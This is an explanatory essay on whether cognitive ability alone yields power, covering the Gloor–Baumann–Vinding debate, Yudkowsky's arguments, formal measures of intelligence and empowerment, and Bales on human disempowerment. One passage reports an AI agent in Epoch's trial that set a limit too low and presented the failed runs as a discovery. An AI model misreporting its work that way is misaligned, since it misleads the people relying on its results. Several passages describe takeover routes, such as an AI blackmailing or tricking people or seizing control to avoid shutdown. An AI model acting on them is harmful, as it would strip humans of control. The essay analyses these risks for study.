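# Does intelligence give power without tools, bodies or resources?

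## The question and the argument behind it

Philosophers of artificial intelligence and people who debate its risks ask whether a mind that starts with no body, money, machines or allies could gain influence over the physical world through intelligence alone. Supporters of the idea usually point to humans, who are physically weak but came to dominate stronger animals. Sceptics reply that humans also had hands, voices and techniques passed down over thousands of years, and that a brain without these would not have achieved that dominance.

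Cognitive ability is skill at perceiving, learning, reasoning and planning, regardless of what the mind can physically do. Power is the capacity to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Much of the confusion in this debate arises because people use "intelligence" to mean cognitive ability and sometimes to mean something much closer to power.

### The dispute about lions

In *Tool use and intelligence*, a 2017 written conversation with Lukas Gloor on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, Tobias Baumann discussed the sentence "Intelligence is the only advantage we have over lions." He thought it was confused. He said that people have the upper hand over lions because of weapons, which came out of thousands of years of cultural evolution, and that a single human without technology doesn't rule the Earth any more than a lion does.

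Gloor first answered by pointing out that early humans and their relatives drove large animals to extinction on several continents. Baumann did not think this settled much, because a species is not an agent with a plan. He argued that humans came to fill a new niche, that of a technological civilisation, and some animals died out because they could not adapt.

In a second answer, Gloor went further and argued that the lion could not have used the weapons even if it had found them. He thought tools multiply the benefit an animal gets from intelligence, by an amount that depends on its surroundings. He imagined a superintelligence (a hypothetical mind far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task) in the Stone Age. It would most likely be doomed, because it might run out of electricity before it could change anything to its advantage. The same mind would have a much better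 chance today, with more tools in reach, and perhaps a better chance still in a hundred years, unless people protected the tools from it. Something similar holds for individuals, since the lion will eat Einstein but not necessarily a local hunter who knows how to keep lions off. Gloor concluded that a quick AI takeover becomes more likely as technology advances.

Baumann attributed the same tools to other people's work. He argued that billions of agents, past and present, have made each human more powerful by building things and passing on knowledge, and that the lion was just unlucky that nobody did this for lions. Gloor asked whether there was then a possible world full of tools made for lions, in which lions made human lives miserable. Baumann said there was, or at least one for chimpanzees or elephants. He meant only that such a world is physically possible, since it is hard to see why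 anyone would build the tools.

By the end, the two held fairly similar views. Baumann called the difference mostly semantic and agreed that intelligence correlates strongly with power in the present world. He gave a "decent probability" to an AI smarter than humans achieving dominance, for instance by coercing people into doing what it could not do itself. He thought this would depend on whether the AI could use humanity's accumulated tools and knowledge. He found that plausible for anything on Wikipedia, but less so for tools that require a body and for tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and never write down. He still resisted the idea of a single measure of intelligence. He expected machines to pass humans in one domain after another, with common sense, strategic thinking and social skill among the hard ones.

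Magnus Vinding conceded less in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”*, his reply to the other two's discussion of his views. He imagined a competent head on a body without arms or legs. It could not escape from a lion, only think of, and regret, all the "non-cognitive" tools it lacked. A non-cognitive tool is any means to an end that is not itself a mental ability, such as a hand, a voice, a machine or money. Vinding argued that humans got ahead through a particular set of tools: upright walking, vocal cords, hands capable of fine work, and a brain that can acquire culture. In his view, the brain is a necessary part of that set but is insufficient on its own for nearly everything people want to do, and it gets far too much of the credit.

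Vinding protested when Gloor took him to be saying that differences in cognitive ability are trivial. Gloor had cited the mathematician John von Neumann, whose achievements no average brain could have matched. Vinding agreed about the mathematics, but he thought von Neumann was a poor choice for the goal under discussion, world domination. He cited a reported remark in which von Neumann preferred bombing the enemy today to bombing them tomorrow. Vinding wrote that anyone looking for a brain suited to taking over the world would do better to study Putin's or Trump's, if it was mainly their brains that brought them to power.

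### Claws, steel and money

*The Power of Intelligence*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes the best-known case for the lion sentence. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and which works on the dangers of advanced AI. The essay begins five million years ago, during a long arms race between species. Animals had evolved claws, shells, venom and tolerance to venom, and no species was winning everywhere. Then came an animal with no armour, claws or venom, and at first no hammers, iron or mines. Its fingers could not cut stone, its body could not reach the temperatures that melt metal, and its fingertips were far too large to handle DNA.

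An onlooker at the time would have had plausible reasons to think humans would never develop steel, aircraft or genetic engineering. Humans went on to develop all three and to walk on the Moon. Yudkowsky then asks why an AI should be unable to do anything interesting over the internet until a human programmer builds it a robot body.

Yudkowsky answers the usual objections by arguing that whatever is supposed to matter more than intelligence is a product of it or a part of it. When people say that intelligence is no match for a gun, he replies that humans had to invent guns. When they say that success takes charisma, he replies that charisma is also in the brain. When they ask where an AI would get money, he points out that the first humans had none either. Humans invented money, he writes, and it exists for them because they go on believing in it.

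The mechanism in this story is bootstrapping, which is using a small initial means to obtain larger ones step by step. Human hands cannot cut stone, but they can knock one stone against another to make a sharp flake that cuts wood. Many steps later, people had furnaces and rockets. An AI would start with a text connection instead of hands.

There are arguments both for and against carrying the comparison over to AI. Early humans had fingers, and even weak fingers are very useful if they can grip. They could also throw stones well and, because they sweat, chase prey over long distances until it overheated. Getting from there to furnaces and rockets took the efforts of a whole species over an enormous stretch of time. An AI, on the other hand, would start in a world that already has furnaces, rockets and people who know how to run them.

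### The argument in three premises

Laid out in full, the argument that intelligence brings power goes like this:

1. Humans dominate other animals because of greater cognitive ability.
2. A mind with a two-way channel to a world full of tools and people can obtain the effectors it lacks. (An effector is anything physical that changes the world on an agent's behalf, such as a hand, a shovel, a robot or a hired worker.)
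3. More cognitive ability keeps buying more power, without running out early.

Conclusion: a sufficiently intelligent mind would become powerful even if it began with nothing else.

The premise about human dominance supplies the historical evidence that intelligence gives power. The premise about channels extends this lesson from an animal with hands to a mind without them, and the premise about continuing returns extends it from human ability to minds well beyond it. If a channel is not enough to obtain effectors, the clever mind is left like Vinding's limbless head. If the returns run out early, it may get about as far as an able person working from a computer and no further. If humans owe their position mainly to something other than cognitive ability, the other two premises could still be true, but we would lose the most familiar reason for believing them.

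Yudkowsky and Nate Soares begin their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with human dominance. The first chapter is called "Humanity's Special Power", according to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 1*. The hard part of the premise is the claim that humans dominate because of their intelligence. Vinding accepts that the brain was one of the causes but denies that it was the main one. Gloor suggested that animals above a certain level of cognitive ability can reap all the benefits of culture, while those below it get hardly any. This is why he thought that even a society devoted to educating chimpanzees would not get them very far. If so, a modest difference in brains could lead to a vast difference in power even though most of that power came from culture, and both camps could cite the same history as support.

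A channel carries a mind's outputs to the world or the world's signals to the mind, and a two-way channel carries both. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the fullest short defence of the second premise. An AI that can talk to users or reach the internet could get help by paying people, tricking them, blackmailing them or simply asking. Crime bosses have similarly run their empires from prison. With direct internet access, an AI could do whatever a remote worker could do. It might also take control of robots, or the company that made it might give it control of them. Yudkowsky and Soares believe robots are held back more by their software than by their hardware. They attribute the idea of an AI stuck in a box to a failure of imagination.

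This premise also limits what "nothing else" can mean in the conclusion. The mind in question has a running computer, electricity, a connection, and a world that people have already filled with useful things. The superintelligence in the Stone Age has only its cognitive ability, and Gloor, who was defending intelligence in the exchange, expected it to fail. The argument therefore supports only the claim that, in surroundings like the present ones, a mind needs very little besides intelligence.

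One version of the question about continuing returns concerns only the mind itself. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky takes up I. J. Good's thesis that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter one, which could build one smarter still. He identifies the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much additional ability a mind gains by using the ability it has to improve itself. The third premise is broader, because the additional ability must also turn into influence over the world.

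Gloor listed features of an environment in which intelligence would give power. The environment should be lawful and varied, with plenty of data. Earlier minds should already have shaped parts of it into things that are useful for many goals. Insights should transfer from one part to another, as they do through language and programming, and a lot should remain undiscovered. He also raised poker as an apparent counterexample. The best player today probably has a smaller edge over the average player than the best player had five years earlier, even though the tools for improving are better, because teaching sites have spread once-rare knowledge and the game is closer to a full solution. Gloor replied that poker is a narrow game whose easy discoveries have already been made, unlike gaining influence in the world at large.

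Vinding expected society to behave more like the poker table. In a more advanced society, an AI's competitors would be more capable and closer to any limits on capability. The AI would have more technology to master before it could take over, and people would know more about the risks of AI and how to counter them. He also compared intelligence to a country's gross domestic product, which is an informative single number but depends on countless separate things. Nobody fears that GDP will suddenly explode once it reaches a certain level, and he saw no better reason to expect this of intelligence.

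The conclusion covers only what a powerful mind could do, not what it would want. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in The Argument, separates the explicit premises of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The first is that a superintelligent AI would be capable of destroying humanity if it wanted to. The second is that it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect. The argument from intelligence to power can support only the first of these.

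### Language models and AI agents

Most of the current discussion is about language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies then train them further to answer questions and solve problems. An AI agent is a language model set up to pursue a task over many steps by using software, accounts or devices. The model writes an instruction, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which writes the next instruction. An agent therefore already has the kind of two-way channel that the second premise describes, though its operators can control how much passes through it.

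Some researchers think the step from agents to superintelligence could be short. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. If AI systems go through a feedback loop of improving AI, Cotra expects the resulting systems to be able to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". She is predicting what the three-premise argument concludes. The magazine adds that many premises behind such forecasts remain hotly contested.

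In late 2026 the strongest agents can carry out large projects on a computer with little help. Anthropic's page on its most capable generally available model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes engineering work that runs for days and involves more than a thousand subagents, each doing part of the job. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* recounts one such run, in which the model started from an empty folder and in eight days produced an operating system that boots on a laptop. The model scores 41.3% on a benchmark of remote freelance work, up from its predecessor's 17.9%, and 64.9% at controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6%. Ethan Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor, told it to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he reports that it screened 22 ideas,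 read the public agendas of 201 local governments to build a service for equipment sellers, and asked whether it could start sending out records requests. He then kept the project to a demonstration. Agents are weaker where a task calls for judgment. The research group Epoch AI gave agents its own office work, and Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) reports that the two best met 65% of the criteria for a human employee. One of them set a limit too low in its own experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented those failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) repeated the exercise with six newer models, and none met the employee standard. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's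 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

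## What "intelligence" and "power" mean, and how the definitions can decide the answer

When people in this debate don't use "intelligence" to mean cognitive ability, they usually mean goal-achieving ability, which is how well an agent actually achieves its aims with everything at its disposal. A prisoner who makes brilliant plans in a locked cell has plenty of cognitive ability but very little goal-achieving ability.

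In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) uses "more intelligent than humans" to mean only better at cognitive tasks such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering. He explicitly excludes broader notions such as "achieving objectives". He grants that these abilities can vary separately but thinks we can still compare minds overall, just as we can prefer a mansion to a shack although houses differ in many ways. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) similarly proposes a measure of the computational capacity that makes it possible to achieve goals, without specifying any goals. The psychologist Robert Sternberg, by contrast, defines "successful intelligence" as skill in achieving whatever you want in life, within your own society and culture.

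The choice matters because "intelligence gives power" is nearly true by definition if intelligence means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and power means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. No historical example could then count against the claim, because if a seemingly brilliant person ended up poor and ignored, we would have to conclude that they weren't very intelligent after all.

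Under the cognitive definition, the same sentence is an empirical claim that may be true in some environments and false in others. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are far cleverer than mice but never came to control what happens to mice, which counts against a simple version of the claim.

An argument can go wrong by changing the meaning of "intelligence" halfway. Suppose someone shows that an AI system reasons better than any human and therefore calls it more intelligent. They then define intelligence as getting what you want, and conclude that the system would get what it wants. They have skipped the step from good reasoning to results, which the premises about channels and continuing returns are supposed to support.

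### Legg and Hutter's measure

The best-known attempt to make the goal-achieving definition exact comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They collected and examined more than 70 definitions, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they condensed what they took to be the common core into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

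They express this mathematically as an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action from a fixed list, such as left, right, up or down. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. In one of their example games, the player guesses whether tossing two coins will give 0, 1 or 2 heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the player should always guess 1. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

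The measure adds up an agent's results over all environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The formula multiplies the agent's expected reward in each environment by a weight, then adds up the results. Each additional bit of complexity halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

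Deep Blue, IBM's top-level chess computer, gets a very low score because it does extremely well in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all the others. A crude program that just keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher. Nobody can calculate the scores exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

Each environment in the sum supplies the list of actions an agent can take. Two agents in the same environment have the same list, so any difference between their scores comes from how they choose. The measure therefore falls somewhere between the two everyday meanings. It counts results, as the goal-achieving definition does, but it gives agents in the same environment the same available actions, whereas humans and lions have different bodies.

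In some environments, an agent's choices have no effect on its reward. Legg and Hutter describe one with a complex structure in which the reward is always at its maximum. We can equally imagine one in which the reward is always zero. A genius and a program that acts at random would do equally well in either. A mind on a computer with no connection to anything is in much the same position, because its choices have no effect on the outside world.

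A high score means that an agent does well on a weighted average over all environments. It doesn't measure how the agent would do in our world from a particular starting position. Legg and Hutter describe agents with very high scores as "extremely powerful and general", and as a statement about the average, this follows from how they built the measure. One environment could be a simulated society of people and machines, where the agent starts with only a text connection and has to get everything else for itself. Whether a clever agent succeeds there depends on how that society works, which is an input to the formula.

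Critics have mostly objected to the weights. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects this justification. The length of the shortest program also depends on which computer runs it, and according to *What the F∗ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a suitable choice of computer can make any software agent optimal. Legg and Hutter had argued that the choice changes these lengths only slightly if the computer is a reasonable one. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points to a more basic assumption, that success in very different environments can be compared and added up into one number.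 Anyone who agrees with Vinding that abilities lie along many separate axes will want to reject that assumption.

### Patel and the most intelligent person ever

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, recounts being asked what intelligence is. He answered that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether Donald Trump would then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel thought this was a fair point, because he had basically defined intelligence as power, and by that definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

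Patel considered falling back on a narrower definition of intelligence, something like skill at manipulating abstract concepts and rotating shapes. But the most powerful people are not the most skilled at this. He suspects that extreme power might correlate even more weakly with this skill than with height.

The Stalin example refutes the loose version of the definition, in which we measure intelligence only by what a person has achieved. It is much less of a problem for Legg and Hutter. Stalin succeeded in one environment, where for decades he could act through the Soviet state. To score him by their method, we would have to test the same decision-maker in all the other environments too, with only the actions available there, and without the Soviet state he might well be unremarkable.

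Legg and Hutter also give an example to show that intelligence is different from success in a single case. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or No?" If you say yes, you get the note, and if you say no, he keeps it. By the 13th note, any intelligent player will have learned to say yes. But the player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the 13th note. Somebody too dim to spot the pattern might say no and live. For Legg and Hutter, the intelligent agent is the one whose actions we would expect to succeed most often, given what it knows. A dictator's career could include some of the same kind of luck that saved the dim player.

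The problem with this reply is that nobody can rerun Stalin's life in a thousand other settings. So people who judge intelligence from biographies will in practice go back to the loose version, and Patel's objection holds against that version.

Patel's narrower definition also leaves out a lot. Judging whom to trust, sensing what a crowd wants to hear and planning a rise through a party are cognitive abilities just as much as rotating shapes is. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly replied to Patel that a genius physicist may be an idiot about social matters, but an AI could in principle have both the physicist's understanding and Trump's feel for people. A commenter on Patel's blog asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president, to make the point that intelligence can contribute strongly to power even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, because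 charisma, appetite for risk and the desire for power matter too.

Patel could accept most of this. He says that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. He objects to inferring power from the way AI systems are currently getting smarter, through training on economically valuable tasks such as coding, because he thinks power comes more from trust and authority. His objection is about a particular kind of cognitive ability, and evidence could settle it.

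### Baumann's "power" and Vinding's tools

In the 2017 conversation with Gloor, Baumann proposed removing the ambiguity by using "intelligence" for innate cognitive ability and "power" for the ability to achieve goals.

This makes the dispute easier to follow, but it has two problems. One is the word "innate". Gloor had distinguished a person's inborn cognitive algorithms from the difference they make after a lifetime of learning and practice with tools, which is sensible for humans. It is much harder to say what is innate in a language model, because its knowledge and reasoning skill come from the same training. It seems better to count learned mental skills as cognitive ability and leave out only what the mind can physically do.

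The other problem is that someone can achieve all their goals without having much power. A hermit who wants only a dry cave and some berries may get both, while a president with grand plans may fail at most of them. We would still say that the president has more power. The ability to achieve goals amounts to power only when we consider a wide range of possible goals, including ones the agent doesn't have.

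Vinding objects to the distinction between intelligence and tools. He thinks "it's tools all the way down" and says one could call him an "intelligence eliminativist". In his account, RNA is a tool that built another tool, DNA, which has built many brain structures that are also tools. He sees what we call intelligence as the product of many such tools, not as a special thing of its own. He doesn't see how cognitive abilities, including those of software, are anything other than tools. He therefore thinks it makes little sense to ask whether humans rule the Earth because of intelligence or because of tools.

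Even if mental abilities count as tools, we can still ask which tools an agent needs at the start in order to get the rest. A shovel helps with little besides digging, while skill at planning helps with finding a shovel, making one, or persuading somebody else to dig. If a few tools are unusually good for obtaining others, planning and learning are obvious candidates.

Vinding replies that tools influence one another in both directions, far more than they do in the story where one set of cognitive tools comes to control everything else. Better materials lead to better ways of harvesting energy, which lead to more knowledge and still better materials. Hands and voices are also good for obtaining other tools. He also notes that chimpanzees beat humans at some mental tasks and that some mathematical geniuses are socially inept, so "more intelligent" needs to be spelled out before anyone can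 say what it leads to. His arguments make it hard to assume in advance that mental tools control the others, though they don't show that the question is confused.

### What power is

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave a definition of power that people still use. In the chapter of *Leviathan* excerpted in *Hobbes on Power*, he wrote that a man's power is "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". He divided these means into natural and instrumental power. Natural power is an outstanding faculty of body or mind, such as strength, prudence or eloquence. Instrumental powers are things like riches, reputation and friends, which people acquire through natural powers or luck and use to acquire more. Hobbes therefore compared the growth of power to a heavy body that moves faster the further it falls.

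That is an early description of bootstrapping. On Hobbes's definition, a sharp mind is already a power, however little its owner has done with it. The question is then how far someone without strength, wealth or friends can turn that natural power into the instrumental kind. *Hobbes and the Question of Power* asks whether riches and friends are powers in the proper sense, and argues that Hobbes's analysis always gives priority to the natural faculties. Even so, Hobbes thought the greatest human power was the combined power of many people, united by consent in one person who can direct it.

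Carlsmith defines power as roughly the type of thing that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives "in a given environment". Money, energy and computers fit this description today, but banknotes would have been almost useless in the Stone Age. Carlsmith also notes that the skills that bring power can change dramatically as society and technology change.

His definition of "advanced capability" in an AI system shows how easily a definition can build in a link between skill and power. A system has it if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level, such as scientific research, engineering, political strategy and persuasion. The definition leaves open whether anyone will build such a system and how much of that power it would get for itself. Building in the link is harmless as long as readers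 remember that he picked the tasks because they bring power.

"Power" can mean the capacity to do a wide range of things (*power to*) or the capacity to get other people to do things they otherwise wouldn't (*power over*). A farmer alone on fertile land has the power to grow food but no power over anyone. A manager can use power over staff to get things done, so *power over* is often a way of gaining *power to*.

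The word "can" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who can understand French. This may mean that she knows French (a competence), that she could understand it if she took classes (a potentiality), or that she can understand it now that she is awake (an opportunity).

People who argue about disembodied minds often mean different things by "can". Vinding's head without limbs may be competent to plan an escape, but it has no opportunity to carry out the plan. When Yudkowsky points out that early humans could get to steel and the Moon, he means a potentiality that took a whole species a very long time to realise. An AI that could design a factory has a competence, but it has power over the physical world only if it also has, or can get, the opportunity to have the factory built.

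### When AI gaining power would mean humans losing it

The two kinds of power also matter because people often infer, without noticing, that humans will lose power if AI systems gain it. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024), Adam Bales, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and acquire a lot of power, and that their goals won't include respect for human flourishing. He then asks what would follow for humans.

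According to the simple argument, whenever one party gains power, another loses it. Bales thinks this confuses power over others with the power to do things. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that power is useful for almost any goal, and this is a reason to expect them to seek the power to do things. But one party can gain that kind of power without another losing it. If a researcher finds a cure for cancer, the resulting wealth gives her more power to do things, and so does the cure for her patients.

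Power over requires someone to be subject to it, but that person isn't always worse off. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the players train and who plays where, with the team's consent and to help them improve. It would be strange to say that the players lose power as a result. Bales reserves "domination" for illegitimate power over people, which by its nature disempowers them. He distinguishes it from "incapacitation", in which people lose the capacity to build a flourishing life, and from "disenfranchisement", in which humanity loses its influence over the shape of civilisation.

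The simple argument fails, but Bales sees two better ones. In the first, AI systems seek power over humans as a means to other things. They might want human labour, or to stop humans from switching them off or building a competitor. The argument is strongest if the systems' abilities fall within what he calls the Goldilocks zone. If they are too weak, they can't control people, and if they are strong enough, they have little to gain from human labour and little to fear from human resistance. The argument is also stronger if force works better than trade. Bales doubts that it always would, because people could retaliate, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, and countries often find it cheaper to buy from each other than to invade.

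In Bales's second argument, humans lose out even though no AI system gives anyone orders. Some resources are limited, so AI systems that take them leave less for people. The systems might also use their power to change the world in ways that make it harder for people to live in. This argument doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, but it depends heavily on the systems' goals. Bales contrasts a stock-trading system whose goal is to give advice on one trade within the next minute with one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. The first needs few resources, while the second might never have enough.

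Bales also imagines a future in which humans keep most of Earth's resources and live well, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. Humanity would live well but have no say in most of what happens. Whether this counts as disempowerment depends partly on how the word is defined, and Bales leaves the question somewhat open.

He concludes that the case for expecting radical human disempowerment is relatively strong if we accept the assumptions of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expect AI systems far more capable than humans to pursue power without limit, but he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. On his analysis, even a proof that intelligence gives "power to" would leave much to prove about "power over" people.

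### Von Neumann, Trevithick and a deposed ruler

John von Neumann is the standard example of extraordinary cognitive ability. On the goal-achieving definition, it is hard to say how intelligent he was, because the answer depends on which goals we consider. He excelled at mathematics. Vinding held a remark about bombing against him, but we can also read it more simply as a wish he had no power to carry out, and the United States did not launch the attack. It would be odd to call him less intelligent for that, so the cognitive definition fits him better.

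Von Neumann contributed to the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. But Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that even with his help, the project took a hundred thousand people several years. Hobbes wrote that "The Sciences, are small Power", because few people have them and only those who know a science can recognise it in someone else. Scientists have trouble getting people to follow them when those people can't see their ability.

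Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine, which greatly increased what people could do. According to Patel, he died in poverty and lies in an unmarked pauper's grave. He succeeded if his goal was to build a working engine but failed if it was to get rich, so his goal-achieving ability also depends on which goal we attribute to him. His case also shows that creating power is different from holding it, since the engine could pump or pull for anyone who owned one, whether or not they could have invented it.

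Patel draws a different lesson, that Britain's many people like Trevithick helped it build a global empire without necessarily benefiting themselves. He compares this with the economist Garett Jones's finding that IQ predicts a person's income only modestly but a nation's success strongly, because the benefits of intelligence spill over to others. "Intelligence gives power" could then be true of a country but mostly false of the individuals in it. Grace expects something similar for AI systems that are only somewhat better than humans. If people own these systems and sell their work, society gets the results, the owners get the proceeds, and the systems themselves end up with little of the power.

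A simple test of these definitions is a ruler who loses the throne overnight. In the morning the ruler has the same memory, cunning and knowledge of how to govern, but the guards no longer obey. In the encyclopedia's terms, the ruler still has the competence but no longer has the opportunity. On the loose goal-achieving definition, the ruler has become far less intelligent in a few hours, which nobody would say. On the cognitive definition, the ruler is as intelligent as before but has far less power. The ruler's intelligence is also unchanged on Legg and Hutter's measure, because only the environment is different.

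The case shows only that cunning was not enough to command the guards that morning. The ruler's mind may still have mattered, since it may have taken a good deal of cunning to win the throne and may take more to win it back. We would learn more by comparing two deposed rulers with equal savings and equally loyal friends but very different minds. If one regularly regained power and the other didn't, we would have some reason to credit the difference to how they think.

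## The least a mind needs in order to act

A deposed ruler still has hands, a voice and perhaps a few friends. If we took these away one at a time, we would eventually reach a point where no amount of cunning could affect the outside world. Computer scientists and engineers have tried to measure how much an agent can do in its current situation, and their measures help to find that point.

### Counting the outcomes an agent can choose between

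In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a single measure, empowerment, to cover very different cases. Their companion paper, *Empowerment*, gives examples such as the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's status in its group and the money in a person's bank account, all of which bring more options.

They treat an agent's actions as messages sent down a line, and its later observations as what comes out at the other end. Empowerment is the capacity of that line:

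$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

Here A is the action, S′ is what the agent observes afterwards, and p(a) is how often it picks each action. I is the mutual information, the number of bits the observation reveals about the action. (One bit answers a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.) The formula takes the maximum over all ways of choosing actions because it is meant to capture what the agent could do rather than what it actually does.

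Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also called *Empowerment*, show that if every action has one certain result, an agent's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations it can bring about. Suppose an agent on an endless grid can step left, right, forward or back, or stay put. After one move it can be on any of five squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. Two moves give 25 possible sequences, but many end on the same square. Going left and then right, for example, leaves the agent where staying put twice would. The agent can therefore reach 13 squares, which gives log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. An agent with no actions has only one possible outcome, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. The formula has no term for thinking, so its empowerment stays at zero however much it computes.

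Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid, without changing how clever the agent is. With five moves and no box, the agent can reach 61 squares, a score of 5.93 bits. If it can push the box and see where the box ends up, the score rises to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 221 distinguishable outcomes. A box that won't move gets in the way and lowers the score slightly, to 5.86 bits at worst.

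If the agent can push the box but can't see it, the score falls back to 5.93 bits, because empowerment counts only effects that the agent itself perceives. Klyubin and colleagues chose this deliberately. If you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire but never perceive the result, they don't count this as your control, even though a neurosurgeon may notice it. This is a drawback for measuring influence over the world, because a mind could have many effects that it never perceives but that still matter to other people.

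### Looking before acting

Signals coming in are useful for another reason, which is that they help a mind decide what to do. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), worked out the most that they can add. They consider a controller that is trying to bring an uncertain system into a definite state, and they measure the uncertainty in bits. Their result is:

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X; C)$$

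The term on the left is how much uncertainty the controller can remove if it observes the system first. ΔH_open is the most it can remove without observing, and I(X; C) is the information it gets from observing. Each bit of that information therefore lets the controller remove at most one more bit of uncertainty.

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off. A controller can flip it or leave it alone, and its goal is to have the switch off. If the controller can't detect the switch's position, flipping doesn't help, because the switch is still equally likely to be on or off afterwards. If it can, it receives one bit of information, flips the switch only when it is on, and always succeeds. Touchette and Lloyd add sensor errors in their later *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, the switch ends up in the wrong position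 one time in ten, and about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain.

A better effector can take the place of information. A controller with a button that always leaves the switch off doesn't need to check the switch's position first. Prior knowledge also helps, because a controller that knows the switch is nearly always off has little uncertainty to remove. But reasoning alone can't replace a missing observation. For example, a mind that knows all of physics can't work out whether somebody turned on a particular lamp this morning.

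Some systems also keep producing new uncertainty. If small errors double at every step and nothing the controller does can slow the doubling, it has to take in at least one bit per step to keep its uncertainty from growing. A brilliant mind that exchanged only one letter a month with the world could give good advice about planting an orchard but couldn't land an aeroplane.

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had earlier proposed a related principle, the law of requisite variety. *Law of Requisite Variety*, a page in the online cybernetics reference Principia Cybernetica Web, gives two forms of it. The first is that the information available limits how well anyone can select the right response, and the second is that a regulator needs at least as much variety as the system it regulates. If a machine has six faults that each need a different repair, a mechanic who knows only five repairs will sometimes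 fail.

A mind with very few actions can sometimes cope with a complicated world. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium looking for food, which can only make its random movements more or less frequent. Those two actions are normally enough for it to find food and escape poisons, because they work against many different dangers. Ashby's law is most restrictive where every problem needs its own solution.

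### What the bits leave out

Bits measure how many options someone can choose between, but not how large the effects of the choice are. Suppose a commander has agreed to attack if a certain lamp is lit and to hold back if it is dark. Whoever controls the lamp controls one bit, the same as someone choosing which side of a coin to leave facing up, but the choice about the lamp determines whether an army attacks. It has this effect only because somebody has already hired, persuaded or ordered thousands of people to act on the signal.

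Counting choices in bits can also overstate power. A prisoner with ten coins can lay them out in 1,024 patterns of heads and tails, which is ten bits. A prisoner who has no coins but can choose whether to unlock the cell has only one bit but more power, because he can use it to leave.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give a mathematical account of this gap. They compare empowerment, measured on the states of the world instead of the agent's observations, with a measure of how likely a person would be to attain each goal on a list if they pursued it. Empowerment sets an upper limit on attainment. Someone who might have any one of eight incompatible goals needs at least log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment to be sure of attaining whichever goal they turn out to have.

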